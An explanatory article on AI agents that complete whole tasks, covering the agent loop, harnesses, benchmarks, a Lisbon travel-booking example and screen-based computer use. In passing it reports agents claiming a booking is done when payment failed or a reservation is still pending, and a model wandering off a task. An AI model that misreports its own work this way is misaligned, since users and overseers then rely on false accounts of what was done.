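# AI agents that complete whole tasks: reasoning, computer use and reliability

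## What is an AI agent, and how does it differ from an assistant?

An AI agent is a computer program that works toward a goal by letting a language model operate other software. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. In an agent, some of that text is requests to other software, such as a search, a click or a change to a database. The software carries out each request and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final message or the program reaches a limit. An assistant answers questions or drafts text, while a person carries out the actions. The same model can be used in either role.

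If someone asks an assistant for a flight from Boston to Lisbon on 12 March for under $600, it replies with a list of flights, perhaps with a recommendation. The person still has to open the airline's site, check that the fare exists, enter the name on their passport, decline the insurance and pay. An agent does those things itself, and if all goes well the person ends up with a ticket. Booking the flight is an end-to-end task, meaning that it is judged by the finished result and no person does the steps in between. Mistakes are also more serious when an agent does the booking, because a wrong ticket can lose the person the fare, rather than the minute they might lose to an error in a list of flights.

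People use the word "agent" loosely. In December 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a guide called *Building effective agents*. It reports that some customers mean a system that works alone for long periods, while others mean something closer to a script with a language model inside it, which the guide calls a workflow. A programmer fixes the order of a workflow's steps in advance, such as searching, sorting by price and filling in a form, whereas in an agent the model chooses each step after the previous one has returned its result. The programmer and blogger Willison praised the guide for choosing a definition and keeping to it in a short commentary, also titled *Building effective agents*. He wrote that most people who say "agent" seem to assume that everyone else means the same thing.

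A workflow is predictable, but it breaks when the airline's site includes a question the programmer did not foresee. An agent can adapt, but it costs more to run and one error is more likely to lead to another. Anthropic advised developers to build agents only for problems whose steps nobody can write down in advance.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes the cycle in detail in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Codex is the company's programming agent, but a booking agent follows the same cycle. Engineers call the software around the model the harness, or sometimes the scaffold.

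1. The user states a goal. The harness puts it into a prompt, which is the text that goes into the model, together with standing instructions and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and the parameters it needs.
2. The harness adds an observation of how things stand. For Codex this includes the current folder on the user's machine. For a booking agent it would be the contents of a web page, either as text or as a picture of the screen.
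3. The model produces output: often some reasoning, then either a tool call or a message to the user. Producing a tool call is all that "choosing an action" amounts to.
4. The tool call itself is a structured request, made up of a tool's name and values for its parameters. In one of Bolin's examples the output names the command-line tool and supplies `cat README.md`, an instruction to print a file. A flight search would carry two airports and a date.
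5. The harness runs the call and appends the result to the prompt.
6. The model runs again on the longer prompt, with the fresh result at the end, and produces the next call.
7. The loop ends when the output is a message to the user with no further tool call. The message may report finished work, or it may ask a question.

This loop doesn't check that the job is done. It stops when the model produces a closing message, and the model can write "your flight is booked" even if the payment failed. Developers therefore add their own conditions. Anthropic mentions limiting the number of rounds and having the agent pause at certain points for a person's judgement.

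Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, an early paper on giving language models tools, put the loop in mathematical form. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. Here $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the rule that turns a situation into a choice, and $c_t$ is the context:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

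The context $c_t$ is the whole history of the run up to step $t$, and it is the policy's only input. If the traveller's price limit drops out of the context at step 40, the choice at step 41 can no longer depend on it.

### What the harness does, and why context runs out

When a model needs to open a web page, it outputs a request and the harness opens the page. The harness also controls permissions. Bolin explains that the prompt in Codex describes which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user before running a command. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted part of the machine, but the sandbox does not cover tools that users connect from elsewhere, which must provide their own protection. Whether a model can spend someone's money therefore depends largely on which tools people have connected to it.

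A test of an agent always measures the model and its harness together, as Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) states.

Much of a harness's work concerns memory. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, including both input and output. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Because the harness resends the history at every step, the prompt keeps growing. If each step adds about $k$ tokens, the $n$th call carries about $nk$ tokens and a run of $n$ steps sends roughly $kn^2/2$ in total, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the text sent. Reusing earlier computation avoids most of the extra processing, but the history still takes up space in the context window. Bolin warns that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls and fill the window.

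Some of the history then has to be removed. The crudest method is truncation, where the harness drops the oldest messages, even though later steps may depend on discoveries in them. Codex uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Compaction also loses information, such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's then newest model, describes another option, in which the agent keeps running notes and the older history stays searchable.

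These choices can matter as much as the model does. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, where players have to work out the rules by trying things. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters, so the model was in effect working out the game afresh each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

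OpenAI had an obvious interest in that finding, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, saw the same thing when it tested GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that preserves reasoning and compacts long histories, both at the maximum reasoning setting. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because a plain harness tests every company's model in the same way, while a tailored one shows what customers would get. The games have fixed rules and a closed world, so the size of the gap may not carry over to booking travel, though forgetting what happened ten steps ago would hurt performance there too.

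### What counts as finished

Anthropic defines the outcome of a run as the final state of the environment. For example, an agent that says it has booked a flight succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. The agent's statement is part of the trajectory, the full record of observations, reasoning, actions and results, which can look excellent even when no reservation exists. WebArena, a set of browser tasks, applies the same rule to shopping. Its graders look for the order in the shop's own records because a confirmation page is not enough proof that the order went through.

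Even when an agent is judged by the final state, someone has to specify which states are acceptable. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, but Anthropic considered the result better for the customer than the expected answer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, which lets people compare different agents, including agents from different years. For example, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records.

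A human baseline measures how people do on the same tasks as an agent, so that the agent's score can be compared with theirs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play its games, and its baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed that level.

Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every requirement. An agent that fills in an expense claim perfectly but never submits it gets no credit for that task.

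A partial score is the average share of requirements met, whether or not the agent finished the whole task. Under this measure, an agent that didn't submit the claim still gets most of the credit.

Partial and binary scores can differ widely. OSWorld 2.0 checks the final state of each task against about 27 points on average. The best agent in the OSWorld 2.0 paper, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a binary completion rate of 20.6%. In September OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the subset of tasks that run without internet access. This doesn't mean that it finished 72.6% of those tasks. The binary score is more useful to a traveller, because a partly completed booking is no use to them.

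### From text commands to the screen

The agents of 2022 worked entirely in text. That October, Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google gave a language model three commands for using Wikipedia. One fetched the opening sentences of an article, one found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and one submitted an answer. For their main experiments, the researchers showed the model a handful of worked examples instead of retraining it. When checking factual claims, the model was right 60.9% of the time with tools and reasoning, compared with 56.3% with reasoning alone. On questions that required combining several articles, it did slightly worse with tools, scoring 27.4% compared with 29.4%. The researchers read through the failures and found that the model often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

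That fault became widely known the following spring through AutoGPT, a free program that the developer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023. It took a goal from the user, had GPT-4 break it into sub-tasks, and fed the model's output back in as its next prompt. It could browse the web and manage files, and for a while it was the most talked-about project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. But it was expensive to run and tended to repeat a sub-task endlessly. Developers attributed the repetition to a memory problem, in which the program lost track of what it had already done.

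Two releases in the autumn of 2024 changed what developers could build agents from. On 12 September, OpenAI (2024) introduced o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. At launch the model could not browse the web, and the version for developers did not support tool calls, so it had no standard means of acting. On 22 October, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced that developers could now have a leading model operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic described the feature as "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and suggested trying it on low-risk tasks first.

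For a few months, one model could reason at length and another could operate a computer, but neither did both. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent whose model could read screens and had been trained to reason.

By late 2026 people use agents for much ordinary office work as well as programming. Anthropic lists four common types at scale, which write code, do research, operate a computer through its screen, and talk with customers. *OSWORLD 2.0* names Claude Cowork, Codex and the open-source OpenClaw among the systems that handle files, browsers and desktop programs. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising calendars, drafting email summaries and testing websites, and tells businesses that it can work in the applications their staff already use, including those with no programming interface. OpenAI's president, Greg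 Brockman, told reporters that the model does such things "often at superhuman speed", according to Fortune (2026). The claim about speed is plausible, since Astra spent about 40 minutes on an OSWorld 2.0 task in OpenAI's simulations, and the median task in the full benchmark takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. But Astra completed, on average, a little under three quarters of what each task required.

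## What must an agent do to book a trip?

Suppose two colleagues, Maya and Thomas, have to fly from Boston to Lisbon on the evening of 12 March and come back on 16 March. They need two hotel rooms for three nights, and their employer will spend up to $3,000 on flights and rooms together. Maya uses a powered wheelchair. Thomas has coeliac disease, so he can't eat gluten. The company's travel policy allows only economy seats, caps hotels at $220 per room per night, and requires changeable fares.

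An experienced human travel agent would find this routine. For an AI agent it breaks down into eight stages.

1. Finding out what is missing. The agent has to notice gaps in the request and ask about them. The airline will want the size and battery type of Maya's wheelchair, for instance. An agent that guesses may apply the wrong rules. Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, a Newsweek article on AI in travel, gives the example of a request to book a trip within company policy, which leaves open whose policy applies.
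2. Searching live prices. The agent has to call the search tools with the right airports, dates and number of passengers. If it enters the wrong year, the search returns nothing, and some agents then run the same search again and again.
3. Combining flights and hotel. This takes reasoning about several limits at once. An agent that settles on a flight first can leave too little money for any suitable hotel.
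4. Choosing. Several combinations may satisfy every rule, so the agent has to judge which one the travellers would prefer, and then select exactly that one. 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026) repeats a law firm's account of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for someone travelling to Naples, Italy.
5. Filling in passenger details. The agent has to copy information exactly. If it enters "Tom" when the passport has "Thomas", he may have trouble at check-in, and if it skips the assistance field, Maya may find nobody at the gate to help her board.
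6. Paying. The agent has to carry out an irreversible action exactly once. If the payment page times out and the agent submits the form again, it may buy four tickets.
7. Confirming. The agent has to check the seller's own record of the booking. According to 24matins, AI agents sometimes show a reservation as confirmed while it is still pending.
8. Handling a later change. The agent has to keep track of how the bookings depend on each other. If the airline moves the outward flight to 13 March and the agent accepts without telling the hotel, the hotel may record a no-show and cancel the whole stay.

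The arithmetic of combining flights and a hotel is simple, but an agent can easily get it wrong by taking one decision at a time. Let $f$ be the fare per person and $h$ the price of a room per night. With two travellers, two rooms and three nights, the plan must satisfy

$$2f + 6h \le 3000, \qquad h \le 220.$$

An agent has to consider flights and rooms together, or go back and change its first choice. Suppose the cheapest Lisbon hotel with suitable step-free rooms charges $210. An agent that starts with flights might pick a convenient $900 fare, which the policy allows, but that leaves $1,200 for rooms that cost $1,260. With a $790 fare, the whole trip would have cost $2,840. Always taking the cheapest fare can fail too, because a $640 ticket may forbid changes or involve a connection too short for someone who needs assistance between gates.

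The first four stages plan the trip, and the last four execute the booking. Only execution changes records belonging to airlines, hotels and banks. Nambi Palanivelu of Cognizant, the technology consultancy that presented the series Mills wrote for, said that AI can recommend but "the system of record has to commit". A system of record is the database whose entry counts as the booking, such as an airline's reservation system. An agent can write a perfect itinerary for Maya and Thomas without reserving a seat. Most of the research is on planning, which researchers can test without buying tickets.

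### TravelPlanner

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, February 2024) introduced a benchmark of 1,225 planning requests. Each request gives a departure city, dates and a budget. Trips last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities. Easy requests are for one traveller, while hard ones are for groups and make three demands beyond the budget. The researchers drew these elements at random and had GPT-4 turn them into ordinary English. Twenty graduate students then wrote plans that met all the requirements, so every request has at least one solution. The researchers also reset each budget based on the cost of the student's plan, since a generous budget would have made the task easier.

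The agent works in a closed copy of the travel market, with six search tools and nearly four million records. About 3.8 million of these are flights, and the rest cover distances, cities, restaurants, attractions and places to stay. A plan has to respect three types of constraint:

- Environment constraints come from the data. There may be no flight between two cities on the chosen day, for example, and the agent then has to find another route.
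- Commonsense constraints are eight rules that the traveller doesn't state. The plan must include somewhere to sleep, for instance, it must not repeat a restaurant, and it must respect any minimum stay.
- Hard constraints are what the traveller asks for: a budget, a type of room, house rules such as whether pets are allowed, a cuisine, and a means of transport.

TravelPlanner's constraint types don't fully cover the Lisbon trip. A traveller can ask for Indian or Italian food but can't rule out gluten, and no constraint covers accessibility or company policy.

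Xie and colleagues ran the test in two modes. In the two-stage mode, the agent collected information with the search tools and then wrote a plan, with a limit of 30 steps. In the planning-only mode, the researchers supplied all the necessary information and the model only wrote the plan. GPT-4-Turbo, the best model tested, produced a fully acceptable plan for 0.6% of requests in the two-stage mode, and the other four models produced none. In the planning-only mode, GPT-4-Turbo reached 4.4%.

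Its plans were often close to acceptable, which shows up in the two ways Xie and colleagues counted. For a set of plans $P$, where $C_p$ is the set of constraints that apply to plan $p$, the micro pass rate is a partial score that pools the constraints of all the plans, and the macro pass rate is a binary score:

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \left|\{c \in C_p : p \text{ meets } c\}\right|}{\sum_{p \in P} |C_p|}, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{\left|\{p \in P : p \text{ meets every } c \in C_p\}\right|}{|P|}$$

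A plan passed the benchmark only if it met every commonsense and hard constraint. In the planning-only mode, GPT-4-Turbo's plans met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints, but only 15.2% of the plans met all of them. The plans met 44.3% of the hard constraints, and 23.1% of the plans met all of those.

Many failures began with poor searching. The students' plans for seven-day trips needed four flight searches, but the GPT-4-Turbo agent saved the results of only 0.8 on average. It then left details out or invented them. Invalid actions made up 37.3% of its tool-use errors, and another 6.0% were loops in which it repeated an action. Some agents never produced a plan because they kept searching for the wrong dates. The database covered 2022, so every search returned nothing, but the agents didn't question the date.

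The model made mistakes even when it had the right information. In some plans it gave the same flight number for the outward and return journeys. In others it wrote that it needed to keep costs down, then picked items seemingly at random, including expensive ones. Even in the planning-only mode, it stayed within budget on just 37.4% of the easy requests and 25.1% of the hard ones. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the way language models write a plan from beginning to end, without trying several alternatives or going back. A model working this way can choose a $900 flight before looking at hotels.

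### Handing the constraints to a solver

Within a few months, *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offered one remedy. In its system, the model translates the request into formal conditions instead of writing the plan itself. A solver, a conventional program that searches for values satisfying those conditions, then finds the plan.

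The model first writes out the steps for setting up the problem in plain English, such as "the first journey is on day 0 and the last is on day 2". It then turns each step into Python code, which for this step is `s.add(And(t_dates[0] == 0, t_dates[1] == 2))`. The code looks up flights and hotels and passes everything to the solver, and the model puts the solver's answer back into words. The solver is sound, meaning any plan it returns meets all the conditions in the code, and complete, meaning it will find a plan if one exists, given enough time. For the Lisbon trip, one of the conditions would be $2f + 6h \le 3000$, so the solver would never return the $900 fare with the $210 rooms.

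On TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests, this method produced an acceptable plan 93.9% of the time with Claude 3 Opus and 90.2% with GPT-4. When GPT-4 first sorted each request into a fixed set of fields, its score rose to 97.0%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, given all the information but no solver, scored 10.0% on the 180 validation requests. The language models could clearly understand the requests, but they couldn't reliably search through the combinations.

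The solver's guarantee covers only the conditions the model writes down. If the model leaves out Maya's wheelchair, the solver may return a plan she can't use. The method also relied on worked examples that Hao and colleagues designed around TravelPlanner's types of constraint. It still reached 86.7% on the validation set when they had another model reword the instructions. Speed is less of a worry at this scale, since a typical search took under 40 seconds and only 1.3% of requests ran past the 30-minute limit.

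When a request is impossible, a solver can also identify which conditions conflict. If $900 were the lowest fare that met the policy, an agent could tell Maya and Thomas that they were $60 over budget and ask whether they would rather spend more or change the dates. Hao and colleagues tested this on two small sets of impossible requests, 51 in total, with simulated travellers who refused to give up one particular preference. Within 20 rounds of suggestions, the system reached a workable plan in 81.6% of cases on one set and 91.7% on the other. Without the solver, it succeeded in about 25% of cases on both.

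Other planners have the language model write the plan and add a way of checking it. In LLM-Modulo, outside programs find faults in each draft and the model tries again, which raised o1-preview to 65% on TravelPlanner. *TriFlow*, from December 2025, divides the work into retrieval, planning and a final phase that refines the plan up to eight times. Using GPT-4o, *TriFlow* reports 91.1% on the validation requests, falling to 80.0% on the hard ones. Hao and colleagues reported 93.3% for the solver method on the same requests, and 98.9% with the extra sorting step, although *TriFlow* describes its own result as matching or slightly beating that method. The 97.0% from GPT-4 with a solver is still the best of these results on the full test set.

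### Requests from real travellers

An agent that scores 97% on TravelPlanner might plan a smaller share of real trips successfully. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ChinaTravel* that the benchmark is nearly solved because its requests follow a template. The requests contain only five kinds of demand, which a model can easily pick out and pass to a solver. The benchmark the researchers built includes requests that 1,154 people wrote in their own words. It covers ten Chinese cities and requires detailed schedules within each city as well as travel between them. The researchers also created a small programming language for writing the constraints, so that a program can check demands such as "arrive in Shanghai before 6 pm on the second day".

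On these human requests, the best neuro-symbolic agent, which combines a language model with explicit logical search, satisfied the constraints 37.0% of the time. Language models alone did so 2.6% of the time. The solver approach still does much better, but much of the difficulty is now in translating requests into formal constraints. If a traveller mentions children who can't eat spicy food, for example, the agent has to work out that this rules out Sichuan and Chongqing restaurants. In the larger set of human requests, 78.4% of the formal statements involved a place or category that the traveller hadn't named outright. Thomas's coeliac disease poses the same problem, since a restaurant database may have no field for gluten.

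People also leave details out of their requests. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference in July 2026, describes TravelBench, which tests whether an agent asks for missing details. Its 1,100 requests come from users of Amap, Alibaba's map service. The agent can answer 500 of them straight away. Another 500 need a conversation with a simulated user, who has preferences that the agent can learn only by asking. The last 100 are impossible with the information and tools available, and the agent should decline them. The agent has ten tools, including flight and train search, route planning and weather forecasts. The researchers stored about 200,000 real responses from these tools to make the test repeatable.

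Alibaba's Qwen-Plus came first with 76.29 points out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.1 with 75.04. These points aren't completion rates, because for the solvable requests another language model rated the quality of the work and the researchers deducted points for faulty tool calls. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 83 on both kinds of solvable request but recognised only 51.33% of the impossible ones. An early version of Kimi K2 recognised 94% of the impossible requests but scored about 50 in conversations. Cheng and colleagues conclude that planning a trip and recognising that it can't be done are separate abilities. A traveller needs an agent with both, because one that doesn't recognise an impossible request may book something unsuitable.

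Two newer benchmarks suggest that agents have become much better at declining impossible requests, but not at pleasing the traveller. In *TREK* (July 2026), GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97.0% of the impossible requests, and 94.9% of its plans for the solvable ones contained no invented details. But it met all of the traveller's stated and unstated needs on only 50.7% of the 533 solvable tasks, and 46.2% of its plans were fully acceptable, compared with 6.6% for the median model. GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.6, so the best score may well be higher by now.

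*Trip+* (2026) uses 153 conversations in which circumstances change, for example when something disrupts the plan. Agents often lost track of what the traveller had wanted earlier, or produced schedules that were possible but didn't suit the person. A simulated traveller tests how well a plan suits the person by going through it minute by minute and rating things like fatigue and exposure to bad weather, because a schedule that a healthy 25-year-old would enjoy might exhaust someone else.

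All of these benchmarks end when the agent gives a plan or an answer. To test whether an agent can carry out a plan, researchers need a system in which it can change records, such as the simulated airline desk in τ-bench.

### What commercial agents book in late 2026

Companies now sell agents that handle all or most of the process. Lola, which launched at the end of September 2026, searches, compares and books within one conversation. According to 24matins, it can book hotels, restaurant tables, activities, events and complete trips at live prices. It draws on Booking.com, Priceline, OpenTable and other Booking Holdings brands, as well as outside partners such as SeatGeek and GetYourGuide. The basic service is free. Subscriptions at about $5 and $25 a month add discounts and other benefits, and the more expensive plan includes a personal concierge. Skift describes Lola as a startup backed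 by Booking Holdings and led by two founders of the travel search site Kayak. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) less exactly treats it as Booking.com's own product.

Booking Holdings is also funding a separate agent called Vayo, with a planned investment of $100 million, according to Vayo's launch announcement of 14 October (Vayo, 2026). Vayo finds existing reservations in the traveller's email, assembles them into an itinerary and looks for gaps. On 17 November, Vayo (2026) announced that it could now book every part of a trip. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *KI-Agent Vayo bucht Reisen auch beim Booking-Rivalen Expedia* that this includes flights, hotels and rental cars, even from Booking's rival Expedia.

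Vayo can make a booking in two ways, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (2026). It can send the order directly to the supplier's computer system or operate the supplier's website as a person would. If a supplier refuses bookings by third parties, Vayo sends the traveller to the supplier's own site to pay. Direct connections currently handle most bookings, according to the outlet's follow-up three days later, *砸億元投資 AI Agent 旅遊巨頭推信箱整合工具搶客* (2026). A direct connection avoids the risk of misreading a web page.

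Vayo is currently available only by invitation in the United States, with a general release planned for the first half of 2027. It checks for price drops after a booking, but under its terms of service either the software or a member of staff may ask the supplier for the lower rate, so a person may be doing some of the work. 商傳媒 also reports that AI tools of all kinds accounted for less than 1% of the room nights travellers booked as of August 2026.

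Google leaves more of the process to the traveller. In August, Byers (2026) announced in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* that people in the United States could begin booking hotels through AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine. The traveller chooses the room type, reviews details such as the cancellation policy and pays with Google Pay. The hotel or booking platform is the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale, and handles any customer service. For flights, AI Mode can compare prices and help build an itinerary, but the traveller buys the ticket from the airline or a booking site. Maya and Thomas could reserve their Lisbon rooms within the conversation if a participating partner offered them, but they would have to enter their passport details and pay for the flights elsewhere.

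Some airlines have begun to limit traffic from AI-driven interfaces, Andrew Jordan told Mills. Jordan is the chief technology officer of Travelport, which connects airlines and hotels to travel agencies. He expects the limits to be temporary, though Travelport hopes to profit from sales through AI assistants.

He also said that disruptions, such as delayed and rerouted flights, are the hardest part of looking after a trip with AI. When an airline cancels a flight with 200 passengers, some need new seats and others need partial refunds, possibly in several currencies and under different countries' rules. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Glenn Fogel, Booking Holdings' chief executive, has a goal for such situations: the traveller would say "yes" once, and an agent would rebook the trip, obtain the refund and order a rental car. Booking.com's current AI voice support does less. According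 to Drift Travel, it looks up the reservation when a customer calls to cancel, and passes the call to a human agent if needed.

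## How does a model see and operate a computer?

Like Vayo, any agent that operates software can use either a direct connection or the screens that people use. A direct connection goes through a programming interface, the part of a system that other programs use. Many sellers don't open a programming interface to outside agents, but almost all of them have a website. To use a website, an agent has to turn a picture or description of each page into an action on the right part of it.

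### One click from start to finish

Suppose the agent booking the Lisbon flights has reached an airline's search form and needs to open the departure-date field. The field is at (1200, 480), measured in pixels from the top left corner of a 1920 by 1080 screen.

The harness takes a screenshot and shrinks it, because companies limit the size of the images their models process. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* gives the limits for the Claude 4.6 models as 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. The full screenshot has about 2.07 million pixels, so the harness must shrink it to roughly 1440 by 810. In the smaller image, the date field is at (900, 360).

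An image encoder then divides the picture into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers, which the model processes along with the text of the prompt. With squares 28 pixels wide, the size that the agent model UI-TARS uses, this picture gives about 1,500 of them. The model's output is an ordinary tool call, made up of the word "click" and the coordinates (900, 360). The harness converts these back to positions on the real screen:

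$$x_{\text{screen}} = x_{\text{model}} \cdot \frac{W_{\text{screen}}}{W_{\text{image}}}, \qquad y_{\text{screen}} = y_{\text{model}} \cdot \frac{H_{\text{screen}}}{H_{\text{image}}}$$

Here $W$ and $H$ are the widths and heights of the screen and of the shrunken image, so 900 becomes 1200 and 360 becomes 480. The harness clicks at that point with a virtual mouse, waits for the page to react and takes a new screenshot. If the click worked, the new screenshot shows an open calendar, and the model can then find the arrow that leads to March.

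If the harness doesn't convert the model's coordinates to full-size pixels, almost every click misses. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a competition for finding information on live websites. It started from template code that treated the model's coordinates as if they were already full-size pixels, so each click landed at three quarters of the intended coordinates. None of the 1,312 clicks in the first full run landed to the right of $x = 1440$ or below $y = 810$. On one real page, three clicks missed their targets by 122 to 189 pixels before Han corrected the conversion, and by 1 to 5 pixels afterwards. A version with this correction and some other changes completed 20 of 24 practice tasks, up from 8.

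The harness had other, equally mundane faults. In 15 of 305 practice runs, the model added stray formatting markers to its replies and the harness typed them into search boxes, so the searches found nothing. According to the template given to the model, ending its text with a line break would press Enter, but the code never pressed the key. The harness also reported "no detectable change" after a successful click inside an embedded page, so the model abandoned an action that had worked. Across four submissions with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, the agent's score rose from 31.0 to 57.0 out of 100. Some of the rise may be chance because live sites vary from day to day, but anyone reading the early runs could easily have blamed the harness's faults on the model's reasoning.

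### What the model observes

A screenshot shows the page as a customer would see it and works with any program, but the model has to read small text and hit small targets. In a month calendar, 12 March may be only a few dozen pixels above 19 March.

An accessibility tree lets an agent choose an element by its number instead of aiming at a point on the screen. Browsers generate this text outline for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. It lists buttons, fields and links with their names and current states. The page's own code, called the DOM, offers similar information in more detail. Both depend on how carefully someone built the page, since a badly made calendar may appear as 31 unnamed buttons. They can also differ from what is on the screen. Han found sites that hide digits behind custom fonts. The code contains rare characters that only those fonts display as numbers,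 so an agent reading a fare from it would get nonsense.

A third method is to draw a number over each clickable element in the screenshot, so the model can reply with a number instead of coordinates. The numbers clutter the screenshot, particularly over a calendar.

Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, compared these methods on 2,910 short tasks, such as choosing a date or closing a pop-up. They also ran the tasks through Browser-Use, an open-source toolkit that gives the model a screenshot, page code and commands that act on page elements. These are the average success rates of six models:

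| What the agent gets | Dates and times | Pop-ups and similar | Drag and drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 59.4% | 80.7% | 57.4% |
| Screenshot with numbered marks | 65.8% | 88.6% | 31.8% |
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | 76.2% | 91.0% | 72.1% |
| Browser-Use toolkit | 83.4% | 96.4% | 29.7% |

The first three rows are directly comparable because they use the same harness. Browser-Use had an advantage, since it could take up to four actions per step.

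How much the extra structure helps depends on the model. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of all the tasks with the accessibility tree and 48.9% with screenshots alone. The stronger GPT-5.4 did slightly better with screenshots alone, completing 83.8% compared with 81.5% with the tree. But on moderately cluttered pages, it scored 72.6% with screenshots alone and 82.3% with the tree. Newer models may need page structure less, but it probably still helps on travel sites, which are often crowded with offers and notices.

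*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on mock shopping and travel sites. The model Qwen3.8-27B completed 74% to 76% of tasks when it had page structure and 48% when it had only screenshots, though the harnesses also differed in other ways.

Date pickers have troubled agents for years. *WILBUR* (2024), an early web agent, tended to get stuck on the ones at Google Flights and Booking.com. In tests by Guan and colleagues, a picker for a range of dates and times was among the hardest components. A person needed about 10 steps to use it, and agents operated it correctly 48.9% of the time. In about a fifth of the failed runs the researchers analysed, the agent lost an open pop-up, an editing mode or a selection before confirming it. In another 12%, it never clicked the final button, such as "Apply" or "OK". On a flight search, either mistake could leave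 the old date in place.

### How the agent acts

An agent can use mouse and keyboard actions almost anywhere a person could work, but one that relies on screenshots can fail on a standard dropdown. The browser draws the list of options outside the page, so the list never appears in the screenshot. In one of Han's runs, the model clicked the same dropdown nine times and gave up.

Browser commands act on an element directly. Han added one that sets a dropdown to a given option and another that fills in a field and reads back the result. Filling in a date field can bypass the calendar, but the agent has to write the date in the right format. If it types 03/12, an American site will search for 12 March and a European one for 3 December. Emelyanov and colleagues built their mock sites to study such differences. The researchers can switch a booking task from a pop-up calendar to a typed date while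 keeping the request and the scoring identical. Their published results don't yet report the versions separately, so they don't show how much each kind of date field matters.

The model can also write code that performs many steps at once, such as filling in passenger details for both Maya and Thomas. This saves time, but the model gets no new observation until the script finishes. If a pop-up about wheelchair assistance appears halfway through, the script may stop or, worse, close the pop-up without the model reading it.

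An agent that books a flight through a programming interface doesn't have to deal with the website's calendar or pop-up. It sends the airports, dates and number of passengers in named fields, and also receives the reply in named fields. However, the seller has to grant access, and the agent can use only the functions the seller has included. If the interface has no field for a wheelchair's battery type, the agent will have to use the website or contact the airline.

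Many agents combine several methods. Anthropic's documentation, *Computer use*, notes that developers can add a command line and a text editor to the screen controls. The results from Guan and colleagues support combining methods, because no single method was best at everything. Browser-Use was the best for dates and the worst for dragging, since its commands couldn't reproduce a real drag. A sensible booking agent would use a programming interface where one exists, browser commands for ordinary fields, and the mouse for everything else.

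### The first two general systems

Anthropic's October 2024 release used screenshots, the most widely applicable of these methods. Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* that developers had to supply the computer and send Claude 3.5 Sonnet screenshots of it.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* outlines the training. The company built on its earlier work on tools and images, and taught the model to count how many pixels across and down the cursor had to move. It trained the model on just a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access for safety. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. The model also corrected itself and retried when something went wrong.

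Anthropic acknowledged that the model could miss brief notifications because it worked from a series of still pictures, which the company compared to a flipbook. The model also had difficulty scrolling, dragging and zooming. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, the model accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session it left a programming task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, an early guide for developers, suggested using keyboard shortcuts for dropdowns and scrollbars and asking the model to check each step before moving on.

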